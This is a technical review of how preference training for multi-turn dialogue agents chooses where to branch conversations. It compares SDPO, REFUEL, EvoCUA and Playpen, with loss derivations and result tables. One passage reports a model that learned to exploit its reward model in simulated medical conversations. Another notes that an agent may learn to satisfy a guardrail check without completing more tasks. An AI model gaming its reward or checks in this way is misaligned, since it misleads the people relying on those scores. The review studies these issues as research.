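The first sum on the right covers the shared turns, which cancel between two segments of equal length. In the second sum, a segment of three agent turns counts the branch turn three times, the next turn twice and the last one once. DMPO's declining turn weights come from the same kind of sum. Equal length removes the unknown constant, but the published SDPO loss also counts each turn once, which doesn't follow from the derivation as written. Nobody seems to have tested whether the 3:2:1 weighting would train a better agent.

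### What the extra turns add

Ma and colleagues compared SDPO with three alternatives, all starting from the same cloned agent. DPO used SDPO's pairs but trained only on the branch turn. ETO and DMPO trained on whole sessions, pairing the same failed conversations with new ones that the agent played from the start. The averages below combine the goal and relationship scores from conversations with a copy of the agent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

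| Training after cloning | Text in the loss | Average, all tasks | Average, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| DPO | Branch turn alone | 5.34 | 4.23 |
| ETO | Whole sessions | 5.45 | 4.20 |
| DMPO | Whole sessions, weighted by turn | 5.43 | 4.11 |
| SDPO | Equal segments from the branch turn | 5.63 | 4.44 |

The comparison with DPO is the cleanest because both methods use the same pairs. Training on the turns after the branch raised the average by 0.29 over DPO, more than the 0.18 that DPO had added to the cloned agent. The methods ranked in the same order with a second base model, from Mistral. Fine-tuning on SDPO's better conversations alone gave an average of 5.17, barely different from the cloned agent's. The contrast between better and rejected conversations seems to matter more than the good examples.

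These margins are somewhat uncertain. The scores come from a single test run, and although Ma and colleagues say that results stay numerically stable, they give no error bars. The whole-session methods also lose their small lead over DPO on the hard tasks. SDPO's lead over DPO on goal scores is largest in conversations with a copy of the agent, at 0.61 points, against 0.33 with GPT-4o and 0.21 with GPT-4o-mini. With a copy, both parties have had the training, and a more accommodating partner also raises the score. GPT-4o judges which turn was the mistake, marks the segment and grades the final test, so some of the gain could reflect the kind of conversation GPT-4o tends to score highly.

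Ma and colleagues also looked at whether the later turns would improve without direct training. They tracked the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected segments while DPO trained only the branch turn. Almost all of the change came from the branch turn. SDPO's gap grew faster, as expected when the loss covers more text. These measurements show that later turns change little without direct training, but the evidence that they needed to change is the difference in scores.

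Given the same number of tries, conversations that the agent played from the beginning scored higher than replays from the turn judged to be the mistake, because a fresh start leaves more room for a good conversation. Yet agents trained on the higher-scoring conversations did worse than agents trained on the replays. Ma and colleagues think their segments use the data more efficiently. Another explanation, which fits their own complaint about whole-session pairs, is that some of the higher scores came from the other party behaving differently from the start, which teaches the agent little.

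The same thing happened when GPT-4-turbo wrote the better side. It outscored the agent's own replays, but training on its conversations gave a goal score of 8.11 in conversations with a copy, against 8.42 for training on the agent's own replays with the same training partner. GPT-4-turbo's replies were much less likely under the agent than the rejected ones were, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this gap hurt training.

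### Where the training stops

Ma and colleagues trained more agents on fixed-length segments to test how much the choice of segment matters. The table gives the agents' goal scores.

| Rejected length | Chosen length | Goal, with a copy | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Set by GPT-4o | Same as rejected | 8.56 | 8.13 |
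| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Everything after the split | Everything after the split | 8.19 | 7.97 |

A length of three messages did better than one, and five did slightly worse than three. The score was highest when GPT-4o set the length, at 8.56 against 8.40 for a fixed length of three. GPT-4o chose three for 89% of the pairs, so the gain comes from changing about one pair in nine. Either those pairs are unusually informative or the gap of 0.16 is within the noise of such experiments. If it is noise, SDPO's lead of 0.27 over ETO on the same score also looks less certain.

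The last row is for plain branched pairs, which split at the named turn and include everything after it in training. They scored slightly below ETO on whole sessions, which reached 8.29 and 8.02. In this experiment, splitting at the supposed mistake improved scores only when the pipeline also trimmed the ends to equal length.

Two of the unequal settings produced an agent that could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute the weakness of unequal segments to the leftover constant, but that doesn't explain the collapse very well. Omitting a constant $c$ from the margin changes the factor on each pair from $\sigma(-m-c)$ to $\sigma(-m)$, which gives some pairs too much weight and others too little but doesn't change the direction of any pair's update. A leftover constant would also occur in the settings where the chosen segment was longer, and these trained without collapsing.

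Both collapses happened when the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one. Its extra turns are ordinary replies by the agent, and the loss lowers their probability without raising that of any reply at the same stage of the conversation. The loss can therefore keep falling as normal conversation becomes less and less likely. Extra turns on the chosen side are much safer because the loss raises their probability, similar to ordinary imitation. When training covers everything after the split, the rejected side is longer in some pairs and the chosen side is longer in others, so the effects partly offset each other. This explanation fits all the rows, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it.

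Segments of equal length can still include harmless turns on the rejected side. In the ticket example, a three-message segment starting at turn 2 still includes the question about the seat. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that rejected segments may include turns without errors or miss some turns with errors, and say they know of no theory that would support segments of unequal length.

The damage may be smaller than it sounds. The loss lowers the probability of "Window or aisle?" in a context where the assistant has already listed the wrong day's trains and checking the date would be a better reply. A model could learn to avoid the question there and still ask it in bookings that are going well, or it could learn to ask it less often everywhere. SDPO's results suggest only that, over two or three turns of social dialogue, training the later turns helps more than it hurts.

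### Critical and improvable

SDPO's instructions tell GPT-4o to choose a turn that matters a good deal for reaching the goal, falls short or could serve the goal better, and leaves room to warm the relationship between the speakers. They don't mention a first error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record how much it contributes to the final result. Step-DPO's rule needs the first kind of label, while SDPO's instructions mix the two.

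In the failed booking, the first error is the assumption at turn 2. But turn 4 also fits the instructions, because the assistant confirmed a paid ticket without reading back the date. Turn 1 arguably fits too, since the assistant could have asked for the date along with the stations. If GPT-4o named turn 4, the assumption would be in both versions and cancel out, so the pair would train the assistant to read back dates but leave it just as likely to guess them. If it named turn 1, the pair would train the assistant to ask for everything at once. These are all sensible lessons, but only the pair split at turn 2 trains the assistant to ask when it notices that the date is missing.

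Ma and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgment by hand. Three of them independently rated 40 random pairs from the finished dataset. On average, they rated the turn GPT-4o named as correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and incorrect in 2.0. For the choice of segment, the figures were 25.0, 13.3 and 1.7. They said that in the ambiguous cases GPT-4o's choice looked reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

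The 5% error rate may understate how often GPT-4o picks the wrong turn, because the raters saw its answer before judging it, and many turns would meet a criterion as loose as "critical and improvable". It would be more informative to have people name the turn themselves and then compare their choices with GPT-4o's. The 40 pairs also came from conversations that survived the replay step, which excludes the cases where GPT-4o's choice failed at that step.

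The replay step can accept a pair even when the judge picks the wrong turn. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly names turn 3, the seat question, as the mistake, and the user notices the wrong date in 2 out of 10 replays from that point. The chance that at least one of five replays ends well, so that the pipeline accepts the pair, is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. The chosen side would then begin with a seat question that had nothing to do with the success.

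The difference between the two scores is also a biased estimate of the difference in Q-values. Gao and colleagues' result about unbiased estimates assumes one rollout of each reply. SDPO compares the best of five replays with a conversation that entered the pipeline because it scored badly, so the replay will usually score higher even if the two replies at the branch point are equally good. A remedy that takes little compute would be to replay the original reply five times as well and compare the averages. This would be a step toward choosing the branch point by its estimated effect on success.

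### How often models find the first error

The evidence on error-finding is better outside dialogue. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions, written by three strong models. Physicists and a debate between two language models helped to locate the first false step, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight other models, ranging from fairly weak to among the best available, then read the solutions and tried to identify that step.

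The eight models found the exact first error in an average of 26.1% of the faulty solutions when they weren't given the correct answer to the question, and 37.9% when they were. In a pilot, six people annotated the same solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% of the time to within one step, so part of the models' low score is due to the labels. On the 19 solutions where every source of labels had pointed to the same step, the models found it 38% of the time without the answer and 63% of the time with it.

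The averages include some weak models, and a physics solution is very different from a chat about train tickets. A false equation is easier to define than a bad move in a negotiation, but a typical dialogue has fewer places to look for a mistake, and the mistakes may be simpler. So the percentages don't transfer to dialogue, and the direction of the mistakes is more useful.

When given the correct answer, the models placed the error too late in 35% of the faulty solutions and too early in only 11%. Yeadon and colleagues say this pattern would fit working backwards from the wrong conclusion, though their experiment can't confirm it. Someone building preference pairs is in a similar position, because they already know the conversation failed.

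Branching too late is worse than branching too early, because a split after the real error leaves the error untrained, while a split before it only adds a harmless turn or two to the training. When two turns are plausible, it is usually better to branch at the earlier one, as long as the segment is long enough to reach the later one. With three-message segments, as in most of SDPO's data, a split one agent turn too early still covers the error, but a split two agent turns too early misses it.

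### Agents that use computers

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also applies the rule to agents that act on a screen. Its build plan for a web-browsing agent includes DPO on pairs from the step-by-step verdicts of a guardrail, an automatic check on what the agent does. The plan moves to the next stage only if the guardrail pass rate rises. A higher pass rate shows that the agent has learned to satisfy the check, but not necessarily that it finishes more tasks, which the plan measures only at the next stage.

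Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) train *EvoCUA*, an agent that operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, partly on its own failures. They locate mistakes by comparing attempts instead of having a judge decide what counts as a mistake. For each failed attempt, they look for a successful attempt at the same task or an equivalent one, then find the first step where the failed attempt did something different although the two computers were still in functionally equivalent states. They call this step the critical forking point.

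Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one gives a definite place to branch, the first difference, but that difference isn't always an error. Two competent attempts can do the same things in a different order. The problem would be worse in dialogue, because wording differs slightly from the first message and it is hard to say when two conversations are in equivalent states. A successful booking might open by asking for the stations and the date together. The failed booking would then diverge from it at turn 1, where the assistant did nothing wrong.

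Xue and colleagues build two kinds of pair from each forking point. The first corrects the wrong action. The second starts one step later, with the wrong action already in the shared prefix. In its rejected side the agent carries on as if nothing had happened, and in its chosen side the agent notices the unexpected screen and plans a way back. In the ticket example, the shared prefix of the second pair would include the assumption about tomorrow and the user's choice of the 8:04. The agent would ask about seats in the rejected reply, and in the chosen one it would say that these are tomorrow's trains and ask whether that is the right day. Branching after the mistake is a fault if the aim is to prevent it, but here it is deliberate, and it may help the agent recover if it still makes the mistake after training.

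Xue and colleagues adapt the chosen replies from the successful attempt or have a general model write them, so the replies don't come from the agent itself. Ma and colleagues' experience with GPT-4-turbo suggests that training on such replies could work less well than training on the agent's own. Xue and colleagues also stress the importance of training on data from the current version of the agent, but they don't explain how this fits with their choice of replies.

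On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a working desktop, the training stage that used these pairs raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.21 points and that of a 72-billion-parameter model by 3.02. These gains are for the whole stage, which used both kinds of pair, and don't separate the effect of finding the forking point from the effect of training on preference pairs at all. Separating them would require a comparison with the same number of pairs forked elsewhere.

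## Branching at a random turn

Picking the branch turn at random means nobody has to judge which turn went wrong, and a failed conversation doesn't have to be compared with a successful one. Some studies of agents use a random turn only as a baseline to compare with more sophisticated rules, but REFUEL, a training method for dialogue, branches at a random turn by design. Gao and colleagues posted the REFUEL paper in October 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

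### One round of REFUEL

Each round starts with a conversation between the current model and a simulated user. It opens with a request from a dataset and runs to a length drawn in advance. The pipeline then picks one of the assistant turns at random. Because it draws the length before the turn, early turns are picked more often. The pipeline goes back to just before the chosen turn, has the model write a second reply to the same history, and continues the new conversation to the same length as the first. No step is designed to make the second reply better than the first. A reward model scores each conversation as a whole.

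Training then minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-(r-r')\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the history before the branch turn, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, and $r$ and $r'$ are the final scores of their conversations. The reference $\pi_t$ is the model as it stood at the start of the round. The bracket is the same difference of log-ratios as in DPO's margin, but DPO only uses which text was better, while this loss also uses by how much. The constant $\eta$ sets how far a given gap in score should move the model.

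Suppose the first conversation asks for the date and ends with the right ticket, the second assumes tomorrow and fails, and their scores are 1 and 0. With $\eta$ at 1, the loss is zero when the round has multiplied the ratio of the question's probability to the assumption's by $e$, or about 2.7. If both conversations had succeeded, the loss would be zero when the ratio was unchanged. Gao and colleagues used an $\eta$ of 100 in the first round and 10 in the second, so in the first round a gap of only 0.01 between reward-model scores gave the same target, a 2.7-fold increase in the ratio.

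### Why two final scores are enough

The right target for training would be the difference between the Q-values of the two replies, which nobody knows. The final scores can replace it because a Q-value is itself an average of final scores. Averages subtract, so for a fixed history and a fixed pair of replies

$$\mathbb{E}[r-r'\mid s,y,y']=Q(s,y)-Q(s,y')$$

This requires that both rollouts use the current model and the same kind of user, and that the pipeline doesn't keep or drop a rollout based on how it ended. SDPO's best-of-five replays don't meet the second requirement.

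A squared loss is minimized by predicting the average of its targets. At turn 2 of the booking, asking beats assuming 63% of the time, ties 34% and loses 3%, so the average target is 0.6, which equals the difference between the Q-values.

DPO would have a different target with the same rollouts. It ignores ties, and its loss is smallest when the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, here log(63/3), or 3.0. If asking succeeded 99% of the time instead of 90%, the gap in Q-values would grow from 0.6 to 0.69, but DPO's margin would grow from 3.0 to 5.4. Both losses favour the better reply, but the size of DPO's correction doesn't measure how much better that reply is. Gao and colleagues also point out that an earlier proof that DPO learns Q-values assumes a fixed outcome after each reply, which isn't the case with real users.

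Although the rollouts run to the end of the conversation, the loss contains only the probabilities of the two branch replies. Later turns affect the scores $r$ and $r'$, but these are constants in the loss, so no gradient passes through them to those turns.

REFUEL leaves out the later turns because, like DPO, it has to cancel a term that can't be computed. It penalizes drift reply by reply, which makes this term depend on the history before each reply. The two branch replies have the same history, so their terms cancel. One turn later the user has answered two different messages, so the histories differ and the terms would no longer cancel. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction with language models, describes this as a technical obstacle to extending DPO to whole dialogues. DMPO avoids it by changing the penalty, and REFUEL by training one turn at a time.

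If the random split falls at turn 2 of the booking, the training compares asking with assuming and has no effect on the seat question in the failed version. If it falls at turn 1, the two replies are probably two wordings of the question about stations. The assistant may then ask for the date in one conversation and assume it in the other, and the loss favors one wording because of what happened a turn later. Over many pairs this evens out, because the other wording comes before the question about the date just as often. But REFUEL doesn't use the clear difference at turn 2 in this pair. An ordinary branched DPO pair made from the same two conversations would train turn 2.

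### Random turns in imitation learning

Gao and colleagues take the idea of branching at a random turn from Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), which studies how a program can learn a task from an expert, such as a human driver. In their method AggreVaTe, the learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action, then the expert finishes the task. The penalty accumulated from that moment on is the training signal. In a second method, NRPI, the learner finishes the task itself, but the situations in which it tries actions come from a separate source, ideally the expert.

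REFUEL uses the learner's current policy both before and after the branch point. According to Ross and Bagnell, an older algorithm called SEARN already worked this way. It followed the current policy up to a random time, tried an action and then continued with the current policy. The scheme is therefore somewhat older than the paper that Gao and colleagues cite.

Drawing the turn uniformly has a mathematical reason. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total score of a model $\pi$. The gain from replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ is

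$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)-V^{\pi}(s_h)\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of turns, the histories $s_h$ and replies $y_h$ come from the new model $\pi'$, and $V^{\pi}(s_h)$ is the average Q-value of the old model's own replies to that history. The total gain is a plain sum over turns in which every turn has the same weight. One turn drawn uniformly and multiplied by $H$ estimates the sum without bias, so there is no need to branch everywhere.

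The estimated value of a reply depends on who finishes the conversation. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can take a short road beside a cliff or a longer, safe one. If an expert finishes every trial, the cliff road looks better because the expert never falls. A less skilled learner then chooses the cliff road and eventually drives off the edge. Similarly, if a stronger assistant finished a booking and always read back the date, an earlier reply that assumed the date was tomorrow would look nearly harmless, because the user could correct it. Having the current model finish the conversation avoids this problem, but the Q-values go out of date as the model improves.

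Ross and Bagnell also warn that one estimate can require a whole run of the task. In a five-turn dialogue, the model writes five replies for the first conversation and three on average for the second, so each trained comparison takes about eight replies.

### The guarantee and its coverage condition

REFUEL's theorem assumes that in every round the regression accurately predicts differences in Q-values, on average over the histories and replies that the current model produces. Under this assumption, at least one round's model scores nearly as well as any comparison model that the training data cover. The possible shortfall grows in proportion to the number of turns. One part of it shrinks with more rounds, and the other depends on the regression error and how well the data cover the comparison model.

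Coverage means that in every round, the current model must have a reasonable chance of reaching each history the comparison model would reach and giving each reply it would give. The theorem measures this by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities. For a history, the user's probabilities cancel, as in the DPO derivation, leaving a product of ratios over the assistant's earlier replies. If the comparison model is up to 10 times as likely to give a certain reply at each turn, the ratio can reach 10,000 for the history before turn 5 and 100,000 with the turn-5 reply included. The bound contains the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 100,000 multiplies the typical regression error by about 316.

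The theorem also assumes a starting model that chooses its replies uniformly at random, and the main experiment ran for only two rounds, too few for the part of the bound that shrinks with more rounds to become small. The guarantee is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, and poor coverage is one of the most important items on it.

In the ticket example, coverage is also a practical problem. Both branch replies come from the current model. If that model asks for a missing date 10% of the time, close to the rate *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* found, a split at turn 2 produces one question and one assumption 18% of the time. If the split is equally likely to fall at any of the four turns, only 4.5% of pairs contain this comparison. With a model that asks 1% of the time, the share is 0.5%, and a model that never asks can't learn to ask from these pairs. Gao and colleagues accept that the method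 shouldn't be expected to match the best possible model, because it doesn't explore strategically.

### Five-turn dialogues with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on UltraInteract, a dataset of complex reasoning tasks. They trained Llama-3-8B, using the larger Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the user and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to score the finished conversations. Each trained model then held five-turn dialogues with the simulated user on 500 test prompts. GPT-4 compared these with dialogues by the original Llama-3-8B, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

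The most useful baselines use REBEL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers with the same squared loss, so the main difference is in the data. Some baselines take their conversation histories from the dataset, and others have the model produce them in conversation. Some train only the last turn and score it immediately, while others train a random turn and continue the conversation to the end before scoring it. Conversations have one to five turns, so the last turn isn't always the fifth. The table gives the win rates in percent.

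| Method | Histories | Turn trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, replies also from the dataset | Dataset | Last | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Dataset | Random | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
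| REFUEL, round 1 | Own | Random | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | Own | Random | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | | | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The win rate at a given turn presumably covers the whole dialogue up to that turn, not just one reply, because GPT-4 is instructed to judge which of two dialogues is better. The paper never states that the dialogues are cut off at that turn, but separate figures for each turn would make little sense otherwise. The win rate of REBEL trained on the last turn with dataset histories falls from 60.0 at turn 1 to 48.4 at turn 5, so its weaker later turns outweighed its early lead. REFUEL's rises from 55.2 to 58.6.

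REFUEL changes two things compared with that baseline, and the table shows all four combinations. Using the model's own histories adds 2.7 points to the average, training a random turn also adds 2.7, and doing both adds about 5. At turn 5, own histories alone add 9.4 points, and also training a random turn adds only 0.8 more. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. REFUEL's turn-5 gain over the baseline, from 48.4 to 58.6, is clearly real, but the gain from adding a random turn to own histories may be noise.

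Conversation length also complicates the comparison. The dataset-history versions keep the dataset's lengths, so about 54% of their conversations have one turn and 3% have five. In the own-history versions, each length makes up about 20%. A model trained mostly on first turns would be expected to do well at turn 1 and worse later, whoever wrote the histories, and this probably explains some of the late decline.

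Gao and colleagues emphasize that their 8-billion-parameter REFUEL model beats Llama-3.1-70B in long dialogues, by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5. This comparison is also weaker than it first appears, because the larger model is far ahead at turns 1 and 2 and on average. The sample transcripts suggest that REFUEL does better in later turns because its replies are the shortest and build on earlier turns, while the baselines tend to start the problem over each time the user writes.

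No baseline trains DPO on the model's own histories with a random branch turn, so the experiment doesn't show how well DPO would do on REFUEL's pairs. The closest DPO baselines averaged 52.7 with a random turn and dataset histories, and 53.7 with the last turn and the model's own histories. With RLOO, a third algorithm, training a random turn from dataset histories averaged 50.2 and training the last turn from the model's own histories averaged 48.0, although Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's own histories consistently give better results.

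A second experiment took the user's questions from existing dialogues and kept them fixed whatever the assistant replied. On a set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, against 80.2% for REBEL trained on the last turn with its own histories. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% and REBEL 73.4%. A model trained on a random turn from dataset histories won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, which makes it much worse than the original model, and Gao and colleagues don't discuss why. Because the user's questions are fixed, this experiment can't cover cases like the ticket example, where the user has to answer "Which day?"

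### Whose conversations the model learns from

Suppose the assistant in the dataset always asked for the date at turn 2. A model trained on turn 3 of these conversations learns to arrange the seat after a list of Friday's trains. In use, the model assumes at turn 2 that the user is travelling tomorrow, and then faces a user who is about to buy the wrong ticket, which never happened in training. This mismatch between the training conversations and those the trained model produces is called covariate shift.

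Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a formula for how far it can go. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average difference between the replies of the trained model and those of the assistant in the data at turn $i$, counted from 0, and let $R$ be the highest possible reward per turn. The total scores of the two then differ by at most

$$R\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

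With a difference of 0.1 at every turn, the bound is $1.5R$ for five turns and $5.5R$ for ten, so doubling the length multiplies it by almost four. Early differences count most because they change every later history, so the first turn of a five-turn dialogue has five times the weight of the last.

The formula limits the difference between the two scores in either direction, so it applies whether the model has become much better or worse. It shows that training on fixed histories doesn't guarantee good results in long dialogues, but it doesn't show that such training does harm. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that training on the model's own dialogues worked better than training on fixed ones across several dialogue tasks.

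Two other papers from 2026 are more favourable to fixed data. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to write code over several rounds of feedback, using histories collected once from a fixed reference model. Its results are competitive with those reported for reinforcement learning that keeps generating new histories. It used roughly a third of the computing of one such method, taking about 17 seconds per training example on 4 GPUs against an estimated 27 seconds on 8. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also collects conversations once from a fixed reference model, then fine-tunes on them, giving more weight to those that ended well. It matches or exceeds multi-turn reinforcement learning.

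The evidence seems less contradictory when one considers which model wrote the fixed histories. If the model itself wrote them before training, they differ from what it would write now only by as much as training has changed it. This is the case in REFUEL's first round, where the original Llama-3-8B generates the whole dataset before any training. That round reached an average of 56.3, and the second, with fresh conversations, reached 56.6. In this experiment, using the model's own conversations helped, but there is little sign that refreshing them did. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) also reduces multi-turn training to single-turn training in batches, for customer conversations where a purchase or a solved problem comes only after a later message.

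Playing out new conversations requires a simulated user, and simulated users differ from real ones. Wang and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for this mismatch, using the difference between simulated and real users instead of the difference between models. They find that a language model only instructed to act as a user tends to accept wrong answers and reveal information too early. In a simulated booking, a user who mentions Friday without being asked would make the assumption at turn 2 look much safer than it is. They fine-tune the simulated user on real conversations, which further improved the trained assistants.

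REFUEL's simulated user is merely instructed to read the dialogue so far and write the question it would ask next. It is given no goal for the assistant to discover. This suits follow-up questions about a maths problem, but it makes REFUEL's results weak evidence about requests with a missing date.

The reward model is another source of error. The scores are unbiased estimates of the rating the reward model will give the conversation, which may not match the user's judgment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on medical conversations with a simulated patient and up to four replies per conversation. The model learned to exploit the reward model with the same patterns it had picked up from single replies. That work averages the scores of individual replies instead of scoring the whole conversation, but nothing in REFUEL's procedure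 would prevent the same problem.

### One rollout per reply

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose one reply leads to success with probability $p$ and a worse one with probability $q$, and one rollout of each decides which reply is marked chosen. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail are ties. The share of the remaining pairs that favour the worse reply is

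$$\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

The table shows this share for three pairs of replies, together with the share if five rollouts of each reply decide the label.

| Chances of success | Ties, one rollout each | Wrong labels, one rollout each | Wrong labels, five rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 34% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 50% | 46% | 44% |

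A random split is especially prone to this because most turns in most conversations are probably like the last row. Two wordings of the station question, or "Window or aisle?" against "Any seat preference?", hardly affect whether the user gets the right ticket. The label for such a pair is almost random, and extra rollouts barely improve it. In a five-turn dialogue, running five rollouts of each reply instead of one also raises the number of replies the model must write from about 8 to about 24.

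REFUEL's squared loss is less sensitive to noise than a loss that requires a winner, because a small gap in score produces only a small target, and errors in opposite directions cancel. It still needs many pairs. If the two replies have chances of success of 0.6 and 0.4, the target averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it takes about 50 comparisons for the average to be two standard errors above zero. With chances of 0.52 and 0.48, it takes about 1,250. No two of these comparisons will have the same history and replies, so the model has to learn that many different requests with a missing date are the same sort of problem.

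Preferences over final outcomes have the same weakness even when no reward model is used. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) shows how to derive Q-values for single turns from a preference between two finished conversations, but does not test the multi-turn version.

Stopping the rollouts early takes less compute and reduces some of the noise, since fewer random events can happen before the score. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) does this for goal-oriented dialogue, continuing from each candidate reply for a fixed number of messages before an evaluator scores it. But the estimate becomes biased if the consequences come later. In the failed booking, two messages after the assumption at turn 2, the user has picked the 8:04 and the assistant is asking about the seat. An evaluator who doesn't know about Friday would see nothing wrong.

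## Branching at every turn

Branching at every assistant turn gives one preference pair per turn, so a booking conversation with four assistant turns gives four pairs, where a random branch point would give one. Each pair compares two single replies, and nobody has to work out which turn went wrong.

Developers of released models use this rule too. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model from the Italian company Engineering Group. The developers turn a conversation with $n$ assistant messages into $n$ training samples, each with the full history up to the message in question. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, write the two replies, and the larger model's reply is presumably always the chosen one. The loss is a variant of DPO. This stage of training raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning,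 from 50.7 to 57.3. But the tests reported for this stage consist of single questions, and the paper does not compare this rule with another way of choosing turns, so the gain is weak evidence about performance in conversations.

The label in these samples depends on which model wrote the reply, and nobody continues the conversation to see whether the reply helped. Labels from games that already have a winner and a loser are more closely tied to results.

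### Won and lost dialogue games

*Playpen* compares per-turn pairs with whole-conversation pairs on games played through language. In Taboo, one player describes a target word without using certain related words, and the other has three tries to guess it. In Wordle, a player has six tries to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters fit. A program passes messages, checks the rules and scores the result.

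The training data came from games that many language models had played for a benchmark. The team first trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 to imitate about 7,000 samples from won games. Both kinds of DPO training, on whole dialogues and on single turns, started from these supervised models. The two dialogues in a whole-dialogue pair share only the instructions and the hidden answer, so they always branch at turn 1. In a turn pair, the rejected reply comes from a lost or aborted game with the same history. There are 10,123 whole-dialogue pairs and 87,626 turn pairs.

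The score in the table is the percentage of games played without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of play in those games. The last column covers games not in the training data.

| Model | Training | Score, training games | Played by the rules | Quality | Score, other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 19.39 | 58.5% | 33.2 | 24.58 |
| 8B | Supervised | 40.11 | 70.5% | 56.9 | 22.53 |
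| 8B | Then DPO, whole dialogues | 32.33 | 63.5% | 50.9 | 19.50 |
| 8B | Then DPO, turns | 33.29 | 71.9% | 46.3 | 20.96 |
| 70B | None | 37.24 | 64.6% | 57.7 | 47.37 |
| 70B | Supervised | 53.60 | 81.6% | 65.7 | 54.40 |
| 70B | Then DPO, whole dialogues | 36.92 | 52.4% | 70.4 | 45.46 |
| 70B | Then DPO, turns | 38.68 | 67.6% | 57.2 | 50.65 |

Turn pairs did better than whole-dialogue pairs in all four comparisons, by 5 points on the other games at 70B and by 1 to 2 points in the other three. But DPO with either kind of pair made the supervised model worse in every comparison. On the training games, the model lost about 7 or 8 points at 8B and 15 to 17 at 70B. The team suspects likelihood displacement. The experiment therefore shows which kind of pair did less damage, but that kind may not be the one that gains more when DPO improves the model.

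The similar totals at 70B also come from two different failures. The model trained on whole dialogues played better than the supervised one when it followed the rules, but it broke them in nearly half of its games. The model trained on turns followed the rules more often but played worse.

The case for turn pairs is a little stronger outside the games. The supervised 70B model averaged 44.9 on two general question-answering tests. Training on turn pairs left that average unchanged, while training on whole-dialogue pairs lowered it to 38.8. On a test of following instructions, the supervised model scored 79.4, the whole-dialogue version 82.3 and the turn version 85.7. The 8B models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. This fits the idea that a loss covering one reply at a time disturbs less of the model's other behavior, though the two runs differed in several other ways.

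### What else differed between the two runs

The turn version had almost nine times as many pairs as the whole-dialogue version, and a different mix of games. The three variants of Wordle made up 24% of the whole-dialogue pairs and 61% of the turn pairs, while Taboo's share fell from 46% to 23%. A model trained mostly on five-letter guesses could differ from one trained mostly on clues for reasons unrelated to the branch point.

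The turns also didn't all get the same amount of training. Plain Wordle has 285 whole-dialogue pairs and 13,788 turn pairs, about 48 times as many, although a playthrough has at most six guesses. Many of the turn pairs must therefore compare different replies at the same position. First-turn pairs were so numerous that the team limited them to 10,000 per game. Turn 1 has only the instructions as its history, so any failed playthrough with the same hidden word can supply a rejected reply.

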